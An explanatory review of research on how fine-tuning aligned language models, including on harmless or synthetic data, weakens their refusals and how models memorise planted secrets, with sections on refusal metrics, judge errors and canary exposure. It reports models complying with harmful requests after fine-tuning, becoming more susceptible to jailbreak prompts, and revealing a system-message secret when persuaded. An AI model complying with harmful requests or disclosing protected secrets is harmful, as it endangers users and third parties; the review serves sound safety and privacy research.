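# Fine-tuning aligned language models on synthetic data: loss of refusals and recall of planted secrets

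## Fine-tuning, refusals and planted secrets: the basic ideas

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A hospital, for instance, might fine-tune a general model on discharge letters so that it drafts new ones in the house style. The starting point is usually an aligned model, which its developer has trained to be helpful and to decline harmful requests. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers (often billions) that determine its output, and this can affect behavior well beyond the intended task. The model can stop refusing requests that it used to refuse. It can also learn private details from its training examples, such as a phone number or an access code, and later repeat them to a stranger.

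Both effects come out of the same training procedure.

### Prompts, responses and the loss

A fine-tuning example for a chat model is a pair: a prompt, and the response that the model should give to it. The prompt often has two parts, a system message with general instructions and a message from the user. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position they assign a probability to every token that could come next. Call the prompt $x$ and the tokens of the response $y_1, \ldots, y_T$. The loss on this example is

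$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the part of the response before token $t$. In words: go through the response token by token, look up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next, take its logarithm, add these up and flip the sign. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss and a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, so unexpected tokens dominate the sum. Training adjusts the weights to make it smaller. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, an early study of lost refusals, used this objective for both of the models they tested.

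The sum runs over the response only. Prompt tokens carry no loss, so training does not directly teach the model to produce them. But every term is conditioned on the prompt, so the prompt still affects each prediction and weight update. If an access code appears in both the prompt and the response, the model can reduce its loss by copying it. When the code appears only in the response, the model can reduce its loss on the code only by learning to associate it with the prompt.

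Leaving the prompt out of the sum remains the usual convention. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) trained 525 models with different weights on prompt and response tokens. The conventional setting did not give the best average benchmark score in any of their 15 combinations of model and dataset.

### The settings of a training run

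At each training step, the software takes a small set of examples, calculates how to change the weights to lower the average loss on them, and moves the weights slightly in that direction. The batch size is the number of examples used in each step, and the learning rate sets how far the weights move. An epoch is one full pass through the training set. When Chatterjee and colleagues fine-tuned on 52,000 pairs, they used a batch size of 64 for two epochs, or roughly 1,600 steps, with a learning rate of 0.00002 for most models. The number of epochs matters for privacy because three epochs train the model on every sensitive record three times, even if the record occurs only once in the file.

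Full fine-tuning updates all the weights, which takes a lot of memory. Many experiments instead use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs less. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method. It keeps an original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes $W_0x + BAx$ instead of $W_0x$. The rank, $r$, is the inner dimension that $B$ and $A$ share. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and a rank of 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model.

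Freezing the original weights does not guarantee that the model keeps its refusals, because the output depends on the sum of the two terms and $BAx$ can cancel part of what $W_0x$ contributes. LoRA is also not necessarily a weaker form of training than full fine-tuning. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports experiments in which LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets when each method had a suitable learning rate. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times higher, so a learning rate that is aggressive for full fine-tuning may be ordinary for LoRA.

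### How models learn to refuse

After its first training on huge amounts of text, a model continues text, including harmful text. Developers add refusals afterwards, mostly with two techniques. In instruction tuning, they train the model on prompts paired with responses. To teach refusals, they pair harmful requests with refusals, and training with the usual loss makes those refusals more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare candidate answers, and training then favours the kind they preferred. Meta used both techniques on safety data for Llama-2-Chat, the open model that Qi and colleagues used in their experiments.

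Early versions of ClimateGPT (2024), a climate-research model, gave unsafe answers even though their training data contained a few refusals. Its developers took a public set of about 1,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, generated safe responses with a version of Llama-2-Chat, and added the pairs to the training set. They did not ask people to write the responses because the work can be distressing.

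Refusing is therefore a learned pattern, and the training loss in a later round of fine-tuning does not specifically preserve it. If the new examples contain no harmful requests, the loss does not measure whether the model still refuses such requests, so that requires a separate test.

### Measuring refusals and harm

The usual test gives the model the same list of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning. The refusal rate is the share of these requests that the model declines. A harmfulness score is a judge's rating of how much a response actually helps with the request. The judge is normally another language model, because reading thousands of answers by hand is slow.

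Qi and colleagues wrote 330 requests, 30 for each of 11 categories drawn from Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies. They gave GPT-4 the policy, a rubric, and each request with its answer, and asked it to score the answer from 1 to 5. They reported the average score and the harmfulness rate, which is the share of answers that scored 5. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, adapted the procedure with a Llama model as judge. On their scale, 1 is a refusal or another safe response, and 5 is a detailed, usable answer that directly violates the policy. They scored writing quality separately because they considered a fluent harmful answer more dangerous than a garbled one.

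Refusal and harmfulness are easily confused, but a model can refuse less often without becoming more harmful. An answer that explains why something is dangerous and points to sources of help is neither a refusal nor harmful, and some developers now train models to give such answers instead of flat refusals. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) compared two automatic judges on the same responses, one deciding only whether the model had complied and the other whether the exchange was unsafe. After fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset, compliance was generally higher than harmfulness. For their smallest model, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth epochs while compliance rose overall.

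The judges also sometimes label harmless answers unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on school science questions with one-letter answers. The model then tended to answer the safety questions with one letter too, and the judge, Meta's Llama Guard, labelled many of those letters unsafe. Measured harmfulness rose from 27.0% before fine-tuning to 48.7% at the checkpoint with the best science accuracy. At least part of that rise is presumably an artefact, because a single letter gives the user no harmful information.

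The choice of test requests can also reverse a conclusion. After the same researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on maths problems, it was less harmful than the original on one benchmark and more harmful on another. A single figure for "lost safety" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which requests were used, who or what judged the responses, and whether the model still wrote sensible prose.

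### Where synthetic data comes from

Synthetic data is training text that a language model wrote. The term covers rather different situations, depending on which model did the writing.

The model that generates synthetic data is often stronger than the one being trained. For example, the 52,000 pairs in the Chatterjee experiment come from Alpaca-Cleaned, a filtered dataset with responses generated by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Developers hope the smaller model will pick up the stronger one's habits, which may include its refusals, as in the ClimateGPT case.

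A model can also supply its own training text. Schaffelder and Gatt had an eight-billion-parameter Llama model answer about 15,000 questions, then fine-tuned the same model on its answers. *SHARD* (2026) directly compares models fine-tuned on their own reworded answers with models fine-tuned on a teacher model's.

One reason to keep these cases apart is that their losses differ. Schaffelder and Gatt measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token, for the small Llama model on different kinds of text. The median was 1.32 on its own answers, 2.60 on answers from other models of similar size and 7.04 on answers that people had written. These correspond to average losses per token of about 0.28, 0.96 and 1.95. A model's own text therefore leaves little for training to correct. We can't tell from perplexity alone whether smaller corrections also mean fewer lost refusals.

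Synthetic data can leak private information when the model that generates it has been trained on private records. A clinic that cannot share its patients' letters might fine-tune a model on them, generate artificial letters and share those instead. Although no artificial letter belongs to a real patient, the model could still copy a real name or number from the records into one, and any model trained on the artificial letters could then learn it. The same risk could arise when a model trains on its own output or on text from a stronger model, if the model that generated the text had earlier been trained on private records.

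### Canaries and exposure

It is hard to tell how much a model has memorised from real records, because nobody has a full list of the secrets in a large dataset, and a plausible phone number in the output may be invented. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018; USENIX Security Symposium, 2019) proposed planting secrets in the training data. It called these secrets canaries, after the birds miners used to detect gas.

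To plant a secret, researchers choose a format with blanks, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits. They fill the blanks at random, add the sentence to the training data a known number of times, and train the model as usual. Because the digits are random, if the model assigns them a higher probability than other digits, that is evidence of memorisation. In a first demonstration, Carlini and colleagues added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small network on the combined text. Given the sentence's opening words and the first few digits, the network completed the number.

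Completion is a crude test, however, since it misses a secret that the model has half learned. Carlini and colleagues therefore defined a finer measure. List every possible value of the secret, order the list by the probability that the model assigns to each value, and note the position, or rank, of the true one. Then

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2(\text{number of candidates}) - \log_2(\text{rank})$$

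A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values. If the model ranks the true code first, its exposure is $\log_2 10{,}000 - \log_2 1 = 13.29$ bits, the maximum. At rank 100, exposure is $\log_2 10{,}000 - \log_2 100 = 6.64$ bits, and at rank 5,000 it is 1 bit. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses someone needs to find the true code when trying codes in the model's order.

A code that the model has never seen is equally likely to land anywhere in the list. Its median exposure is therefore 1 bit, so an exposure of 1 bit is not a sign of a leak. An unseen code can score much higher by chance, and one in a hundred will reach 6.64 bits or more. In a set of 64 unseen codes, the odds are nearly even that at least one will, which is a good reason to plant many canaries and look at the median.

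Comparing exposure values across experiments also requires care, because the maximum depends on the number of candidates. An exposure of 13.29 bits is the maximum for a four-digit code, so it would be a complete success. For a nine-digit number, it would be only a partial success because the maximum is about 29.9 bits.

A high rank also does not guarantee that the model will output the secret. In one test with nine-digit numbers, the planted number ranked first out of a billion, but it began with 2 and the network's most likely first digit was 0. Software that always picks the most likely next token would have got the first digit wrong. Someone with a better search method, or who already knew the first few digits, could still have found the number. Getting a model to output a training secret that is not in the prompt is called extraction, and it should be reported alongside exposure.

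### Copying, recall and disclosure

People use the word "leak" for events with different causes. If a customer's message contains the code 2893 and the model repeats it in its reply, the model is copying from the message. It could have given the same reply even if the code had not been in its training data, so the reply is not evidence of memorisation.

A model recalls a code when the code comes from its weights, and copies it when the code comes from the prompt. To tell which it is doing, a tester can remove the code from the prompt or replace it with another, leaving the rest unchanged. If the planted code is 2893 and the tester replaces it with 4410, a model that answers 4410 is copying and one that answers 2893 is recalling. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) used both changes in canary experiments at OpenAI, described in *Unmasking the Secret Code*. Models that copied a code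 perfectly often showed almost no sign of recalling it.

In the remaining event, the model discloses a secret it was supposed to protect. A shop might put a staff discount code in the system message and tell the model never to reveal it. If a customer persuades the model to reveal the code, the model has disobeyed the instruction. Cleaning the training data would not have helped, because the code came from the prompt. A model can also be trained to withhold a secret stored in its weights. It then leaks the secret only if it both recalls it and fails to refuse.

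## How far refusals fall after training on harmless data

Researchers call training data harmless, or benign, when it contains no harmful requests or answers. Examples include recipes, summaries and school maths problems. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data made both of the models they tried less safe. A business could therefore make a model less safe without expecting to, for example by fine-tuning it on product manuals.

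### The 2023 results

The researchers fine-tuned two models: Llama-2-7b-Chat, the seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's open model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, without access to the weights. The harmless data came from two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. An OpenAI model wrote the Alpaca collection, and employees of the software company Databricks wrote Dolly. Both include some examples that touch on safety, which might have helped the models to keep refusing, so the researchers removed examples containing sensitive phrases. That left about 50,000 pairs in Alpaca and 14,624 in Dolly. They trained for one epoch and put their 330 harmful requests to each model before and after.

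GPT-4 gave the top harmfulness score to one of Llama's 330 answers (0.3%) before Llama was trained on Alpaca, and to 53 (16.1%) afterwards. With Dolly, the share of answers with the top score rose from 0.6% to 12.1%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's share started higher and rose more, from 5.5% to 31.8% with Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% with Dolly. Most answers still scored below the top of the five-point scale, and Llama's average rose from 1.05 to 1.79 after training on Alpaca.

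Both models' refusals were consistently weaker for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for the other categories, whichever harmless dataset was used. Qi and colleagues suspected that the original safety training had covered these subjects less well, though they could not rule out a cause in the pretraining data. GPT-3.5 Turbo's general ability also fell after training on Alpaca. Its score on MT-Bench, which runs from 1 to 10, dropped from 8.00 to 6.68.

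The same paper reports much larger increases from a different experiment, in which the researchers trained both models for five epochs on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The share of top scores rose from 1.8% to 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 80.0% for Llama. Training on Alpaca, which has 500 times as many examples, produced less than a third of that increase in GPT-3.5 Turbo and about a fifth of it in Llama.

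### How much the score moves by chance

Researchers usually run each fine-tuning experiment once because training and testing cost money. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeated theirs to see how much the results varied. They trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model and a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, each on Dolly and, separately, on an equally large sample of Alpaca. They ran every combination five times with different random seeds, which determine the software's random choices, such as the order of the training examples. Saving a copy after each of five epochs gave them 100 fine-tuned versions. They made another 50 by training the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, which raised compliance much less.

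The test used 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark. A judge model decided whether each answer did what the request asked. The paper's "harmfulness score" is the share of answers that did, so it is a compliance rate and does not measure how dangerous the answers were.

Compliance rose substantially in all four combinations of model and dataset, but the size of the rise varied. After four epochs on Dolly, the Llama model complied with 73% to 82% of the requests depending only on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests. Part of this variation came from how the models generated their answers. At temperature 0, a model always picks the most probable next token, while at higher temperatures it sometimes picks a less probable one. Fraser and colleagues measured the widest spread at 0.7, where randomness in training and in the answers adds up. At that temperature, one fine-tuned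 Llama model, asked for abuse aimed at Asian students, scolded the user on one attempt and wrote the abuse on another.

A nine-point spread is enough to reverse a comparison between two datasets or two safety methods run only once, but it casts little doubt on the rise itself. More awkwardly, the paper describes both models as instruction-tuned but links to the versions that Meta and Mistral published without instruction tuning. If the researchers used those versions, the models had fewer refusals to lose than a properly aligned model would.

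Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, and its compliance went down. Qi and colleagues had found the opposite with GPT-3.5 Turbo two years earlier. According to the service's log, OpenAI had checked the new model against its usage policies before releasing it, and Fraser and colleagues suspected that the company had also added safeguards. An outsider can't separate the effect of the training from that of any added safeguards. Even so, some of the fine-tuned model's answers were more abusive than any the team had seen from the original.

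### Choosing the version a user would keep

Vishnubhotla and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Fraser's, objected that experimenters also often choose the number of epochs and the LoRA settings arbitrarily. Someone who needs the model for a task will keep whichever version does it best, so the team argued that experimenters should measure safety on that version.

The experiments used four datasets with answers that software could check: maths word problems (GSM8K), science questions with worked reasoning (Science10k), school science questions with a one-letter answer (ARC), and true-or-false questions about a passage (BoolQ). A fifth dataset, Alpaca, has no standard measure of accuracy but allowed comparison with earlier work. Four models, five datasets and four LoRA settings gave 80 training runs of five epochs each. After every epoch, the model responded to 1,840 harmful requests, and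 Llama Guard judged the responses.

Harmfulness generally rose in the first epoch or two and then fell back. Averaged across the training tasks, only the one-billion-parameter Llama model became more harmful. The eight-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models ended close to where they started. The four-billion-parameter Qwen model started out far more harmful than the others and became less so. Accuracy was usually highest at the last epoch, so a user would probably have kept a late version rather than a more harmful early one.

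Qi and colleagues trained for one epoch in their main test, so they may have measured the models when they were close to their most harmful. In a side experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% after one epoch of Alpaca to 23.0% after five. They attributed the drop to overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely and gets worse at answering everything else, including harmful requests. Vishnubhotla and colleagues left the cause of the recovery open.

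For each model and task, the table gives the percentage of answers that Llama Guard judged harmful in the most accurate version.

| Model | Before | GSM8K | Science10k | ARC | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama-8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen-4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen-8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

The two very high figures, both for Qwen models trained on ARC, are the least reliable in the table because Llama Guard often misclassified these models' one-letter answers as unsafe. In the remaining results, neither eight-billion-parameter model's score changes by more than about three points.

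The strangest result is from the four-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose score rose after training on ARC and fell after training on BoolQ, even though both tasks teach it to reply with a single letter or word. It seems unlikely that ARC's science questions removed the model's caution while BoolQ's reading questions made it complete. The difference may be due as much to how Llama Guard classifies a bare "C" or "False" as to any change in what the model is willing to do.

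### When compliance and harmfulness disagree

Fraser and colleagues found that compliance kept rising or stayed high over five epochs, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmfulness fell back. Both tested a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The learning rate was ten times higher in the newer study, but the choice of measure alone can produce the same difference in results. It did so when Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored their small Llama model for both compliance and harmfulness.

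*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of how language models handle harmful and innocent requests, labels every answer as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. A shift from refusals to safe compliance lowers the refusal rate without raising the unsafe compliance rate. Fine-tuned models also produce answers that fit none of the labels well, such as a reply that opens with "Sure, here is how" and continues with gibberish.

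Here is an invented example. Suppose a tester puts 100 harmful requests to a model before and after fine-tuning, and reads every answer carefully.

| Kind of answer (invented figures) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 90 | 70 |
| Explains the danger and suggests where to get help | 4 | 10 |
| Sets out to comply, then turns to nonsense | 0 | 12 |
| Gives real help with the harmful request | 6 | 8 |

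The refusal rate has dropped by 20 points. Compliance has risen from 6% to 20% according to a judge that counts every attempt to comply, but from 6% to 8% according to a judge that counts only usable harmful content. If the second judge also mistakes half of the nonsense for harmful content, its figure after training is 14%. The first three results can all be accurate for the same model, yet they give quite different impressions of how much it has changed.

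Real outputs show the same kind of gap. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared two automatic scorers on 91,090 answers to harmful requests, most of them from models they had deliberately damaged. One scorer looked for phrases typical of a refusal, and the other was Llama Guard. The scorers disagreed on 9,653 answers, about one in ten. In 92% of these disagreements, Llama Guard rated the answer safe even though it contained no recognisable refusal. Subtracting the harmfulness rate from 100% is therefore a poor way to estimate the refusal rate.

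A model can comply with a nasty request and still give a harmless answer. Fraser and colleagues asked their models for insults to use on a relative at dinner. After training on Dolly, the Llama model produced a mild remark about the economy and the Mistral model produced a list of abuse. The judge counted both as compliance, but a separate tool that estimates toxicity from 0 to 1 gave the remark 0.04 and the list 0.90. Across all the hate-speech requests, training on Dolly made the Mistral model's answers more toxic on average, but hardly changed the toxicity of the Llama model's answers, even though it complied more often.

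Phrase matching also makes mistakes. Qi and colleagues found that the software counted some harmful instructions as refusals because they ended with a warning that the act was "illegal". It also counted an answer about responsible gambling as harmful because it contained no refusal phrase, though the model had been asked to advertise a betting system that always wins. After training on Alpaca, their Llama model's rate of harmful answers was 16.1% by GPT-4's scoring, but only 5.2% by phrase matching on another public list of requests. Both the list and the scorer changed, so it's unclear how much each contributed to the gap. GPT-4's scores did match human ratings reasonably well. When four of the researchers sorted 400 answers into harmful and not harmful, their agreement with GPT-4 was 0.79, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

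Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on legal text and detected refusals by searching its answers for phrases such as "I can't". The first version of the paper reported a collapse in safety because the model appeared to answer 70.2% of harmful requests. However, the search recognized only straight apostrophes, and the model often used curly ones, so many refusals were missed. After the correction, the figure was 10.2%.

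### Other models and other subjects

With that error fixed, Paramkusham's experiment is one of the more useful tests of specialised training because it covers several subjects and repeats each run with three seeds. The training sets held between 9,502 and 15,000 examples from medicine, law or finance. Two of the models refused most harmful requests before this training. The table shows the percentage of 200 harmful requests that these two models did not refuse.

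| Model | Before | Medicine | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 1.5 | 11.8 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5 | 13.3 | 10.2 | 11.2 |

All six figures rose, by 0.7 to 10.3 percentage points. The smallest rise is one or two requests out of 200, which is within the variation between seeds, but the rise for Gemma on medical questions is well outside it. A third model, TinyLlama, refused none of the requests before fine-tuning, so its refusal rate could not fall. The models are small, and the paper is a preprint by one independent researcher. Its scorer detects only missing refusals, so the percentages are upper estimates of how often the models gave harmful help, provided that the phrase list did not mistake harmful answers for refusals.

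Larger models have also lost safety after narrow training. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 and Mistral models answered more harmful requests after training on maths problems, film-review sentiment or code. Adding harmful examples to the same datasets made the increase larger. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model after LoRA training on GSM8K. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also used LoRA to train that model on GSM8K, but the rate of harmful answers in their most accurate version rose only from 5.1% to 6.9%. The test requests, the scorer and the training settings could each explain part of the difference. It may also matter that *RefusalGuard* and *Unforgotten Safety* both set out to prevent safety loss. Researchers testing a remedy need an unprotected model that becomes less safe, and they have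 little reason to look for ordinary training settings that cause little loss.

Published medical models also show mixed results. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. UltraMedical was consistently safer than the general model it was built from, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test built on Japanese medical conversations, compared two medical models with the Qwen3 models they were built from. The 8-billion-parameter medical model scored 4.50 for safety, against 5.60 for the original Qwen3 model. The gap was wider at 32 billion parameters, 4.85 against 6.40. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had found their larger models steadier than the smallest one, but given these scores, size does not look like dependable protection. The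 developers of these medical models made many choices at once, though, so comparing the finished models cannot show which choice caused the drop in safety.

Training on harmless data can reduce refusals. Separate research groups have found this in Llama, Mistral, Gemma and GPT models, with data ranging from general instructions to medical exam questions, and in Fraser's experiments the effect was larger than the variation between seeds. However, several models in the newer tests showed no change or improved. The effect also has no typical size. Even excluding the one-letter answers, the measured rises range from less than one percentage point to more than 25, and an unknown part of that range comes from the choice of requests and judge.

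## Whether synthetic training text is safer than human text

Part of this range may come from who wrote the training answers. A language model's answer is often close to what the model in training would have written anyway, so training on it might change the model less than training on a human answer would. Schaffelder and Gatt tested this by keeping the questions the same and changing who wrote the answers. Training on human answers weakened refusals of plainly worded harmful requests far more than training on synthetic answers did. Synthetic answers gave much less reliable protection when the researchers added jailbreak prompts, which are text designed to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse.

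### The same questions with different answers

The questions came from the Dolly dataset, in which people wrote the original answers. Schaffelder and Gatt set aside a tenth of the questions and used the other 13,500 or so for training. They produced single-source sets of synthetic answers, in which one Llama 3.1 model answered every question, and multi-source sets, in which four models of similar size each answered a quarter. They fine-tuned the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 Instruct, using LoRA with a rank of 16, a learning rate of 0.00005 and three epochs in every run.

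The researchers tested the models on 886 harmful requests from RefusalBench, a public collection, and on 1,120 harder prompts made by combining 40 of those requests with each of 28 jailbreak texts. An unmodified Llama 70B model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness and separately for quality. These are the average scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Author of the training answers | Harmfulness, plain requests | Harmfulness, jailbreaks | Quality, plain requests | Quality, jailbreaks |
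|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.18 | 2.46 | 4.95 | 4.46 |
| The model itself | 1.27 | 3.54 | 4.92 | 4.39 |
| Four small models | 1.21 | 3.31 | 4.93 | 4.10 |
| People | 3.11 | 3.24 | 2.79 | 2.70 |

After fine-tuning on human answers, the model was nearly as harmful without a jailbreak as with one. It still refused most plain requests after fine-tuning on synthetic answers, but it complied with jailbreaks more often than before fine-tuning. Training on its own text weakened its resistance to jailbreaks slightly more than training on human text did.

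### How usable the harmful answers were

Training on human answers also made the model write worse. When asked how to steal from an office, it listed 52 tips, many nearly identical. The judge gave this answer 5 for harmfulness and 1 for quality.

The judge gave a harmfulness score of 4 or 5 to 47.2% of the answers to plain requests from the model trained on human text (about 418 of 886), compared with 3.9% (about 34) from the model trained on its own text. Schaffelder and Gatt also counted the answers that scored at least 4 for both harmfulness and quality, which they call the "danger zone". The two models contributed equal shares of these answers. The model trained on its own text gave only about 34 harmful answers, so the one trained on human text can't have contributed many more than that. Its other 380 or so harmful answers were of poor or middling quality.

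With jailbreaks, 39.4% of all answers from the four versions of the 8-billion-parameter model, including the original, fell in the danger zone, meaning they were both harmful and well written. The paper's figure of 36.3% for the version trained on its own text is that version's share of these dangerous answers, not its failure rate. Four equally dangerous versions would each have a 25% share. Because every version answered the same 1,120 prompts, the shares can be converted into rates. About 57% of answers were dangerous after training on the model's own text, 46% after training on text from four models, and 20% after training on human text, compared with 35% for the original model. By this measure, human text made the model less dangerous under jailbreaks, but only because the model wrote so badly after training on it.

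The quality scores should be read with some caution because the judge seems to favor text written by models. In another part of the paper, it rated news summaries by people about one point lower, on a five-point scale, than summaries by models. Some of that difference may be because the human summaries were worse, but a judge with this bias would probably also give lower scores to a model that had learned to write like a person. The gap on plain requests is about two points, so a one-point bias could explain some of it but not all.

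### A larger model and more authors

The 70-billion-parameter model had seven different training sets. The table shows its average harmfulness after each.

| Author of the training answers | Plain requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.31 | 1.56 |
| People | 2.21 | 2.96 |
| Llama 8B | 1.48 | 3.39 |
| Four small models | 1.17 | 2.51 |
| Llama 70B (the model itself) | 1.33 | 1.84 |
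| Four medium-sized models | 1.30 | 2.10 |
| Llama 405B | 1.26 | 2.13 |
| Four large models | 1.36 | 2.94 |

Human answers again did the most damage on plain requests. Under jailbreaks, the model's own answers did the least damage and answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama did the most, followed by human answers. Using answers from four models instead of one reduced the damage when those models were small and increased it when they were medium-sized or large. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that several large models might teach conflicting versions of a safety policy, but they did not test this. The comparison also doesn't isolate diversity, because going from one model to four changes which models wrote the text.

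In the paper's results, four of the six models trained on human answers or on answers from small models gave seriously harmful responses more than half the time, all under jailbreaks: the three fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter models and the larger model trained on Llama 8B's answers. The paper's text overstates the count as five.

The fine-tuned models all belonged to one family, every run used LoRA, and the test conversations were all single-turn and in English. The paper also reports no repeat runs with other random seeds, so the small difference between 3.24 and 3.31 could be due to chance, though the jump from 1.18 to 3.11 is much harder to explain that way.

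### Distance from the model's own text

Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that human answers do more damage on plain requests because they are further from what the model would have written. Training on them changes the model's output more and may undo some of its safety training. Schaffelder and Gatt measured the distance with perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token.

A model that always chose between seven equally likely tokens would have a perplexity of 7. One divided by the perplexity is the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gave to the next token. The 8-billion-parameter model's median perplexity was 1.32 on its own answers (a typical probability of about 0.76), 2.60 on those of other small models (about 0.38) and 7.04 on human answers (about 0.14).

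Perplexity is only a rough measure of distance, because some text is hard for any model to predict. An identity used in *ThinkSafe* (2026), a study of safety examples that reasoning models write for themselves, separates the two causes. If the training text comes from a distribution $q$ and the model's own distribution is $p$, the expected loss is

$$H(q, p) = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The first term, the entropy of $q$, is the unpredictability of the text itself. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the extra loss that comes from the difference between $q$ and $p$, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. Training can reduce only the second term. Human answers could therefore have a high perplexity partly because people write less predictably, not only because they write differently from the model.

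If a model trained on unaltered samples of its own output, $q$ would equal $p$ and the updates would cancel out on average. Schaffelder and Gatt came close to this, but they generated the answers at a temperature of 0.7 and excluded the least likely tokens. That makes the text more predictable than the model's natural output, so training on it should narrow the model's output a little. Their measurements fit this. They used the original 8-billion-parameter model to score each fine-tuned version's answers to held-out questions. The original model's average perplexity was 1.30 on its own answers. On the fine-tuned versions' answers, it was 1.26 after training on the model's own text, 1.38 after training on text from four models and 2.68 after training on human text.

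So the version trained on human answers did move furthest, and it lost the most refusals on plain requests. The jailbreak results are harder to explain, because the version trained on its own text moved very little by this measure yet became the most harmful of the four. Before any fine-tuning, 38% of the jailbreak prompts got a seriously harmful answer, compared with about 1% of the plain requests. Perhaps a small change matters more when a prompt is already close to working. That might explain why every kind of training made jailbreaks more effective, but not why the model's own text had the largest effect.

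The answers also differed in length, with the human ones averaging 79 tokens and the 8-billion-parameter model's own averaging 248. A model trained on the human set was learning to be brief as well as to write like a person, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

When Fraser and colleagues trained their small Llama model on its own answers, the results independently supported the distance explanation. With the Dolly questions, compliance fell after one epoch and ended only slightly above where it started, whereas training on the original answers raised it substantially. The questions and training settings were the same, so the mechanics of fine-tuning, such as adding LoRA matrices, can't explain most of the damage.

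The same Alpaca comparison shows that synthetic text is not protective in itself. The original Alpaca answers are also synthetic, yet training on them raised compliance much more than training on the Llama model's own answers. Similarity to what the model being trained would have written seems to matter more than whether a person or a model wrote the text.

*Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes ordinary fine-tuning as pulling a model's output towards that of the dataset. To narrow the gap between the two, it proposes self-distillation, which trains a model on text it has produced itself. Such text is not private just because it is close to the model's usual output, since a model also assigns high probability to secrets it has memorised.

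### Training on its own output again and again

A model's answers are typical of the version that wrote them, so training on them can change the model only slightly. If the model repeatedly writes new answers and trains on them, these small changes can take it further and further from the original. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, found that a model can lose most of its refusals this way, even if it starts from safe answers.

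In their procedure, one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a request and a short cue, such as the word "Excellent". The student sees only the request. The teacher writes an answer, and training then moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $x$ is the request, $f$ is the cue and $y$ is the teacher's answer. After each update, the changed model becomes the teacher for the next one. The researchers call this off-policy training. They also tried an on-policy version, in which the student writes the answer and the teacher only supplies probabilities for its tokens.

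The training set was 20 harmful requests. Before training, Alibaba's Qwen3 14B and Microsoft's Phi-4 14B either refused them or gave what the researchers considered a safe answer. Each update used one request and could change all the weights. The main test was SORRY-Bench, which shares no requests with the training set. The table gives the percentage of requests each model complied with after off-policy training with the cue "Excellent".

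| Requests used in training | Qwen3 14B | Phi-4 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31 | 26 |
| 20 harmful | 97 | 94 |
| 5 harmful and 15 harmless | 72 | 90 |
| Harmless only, specially selected | 83 | 70 |

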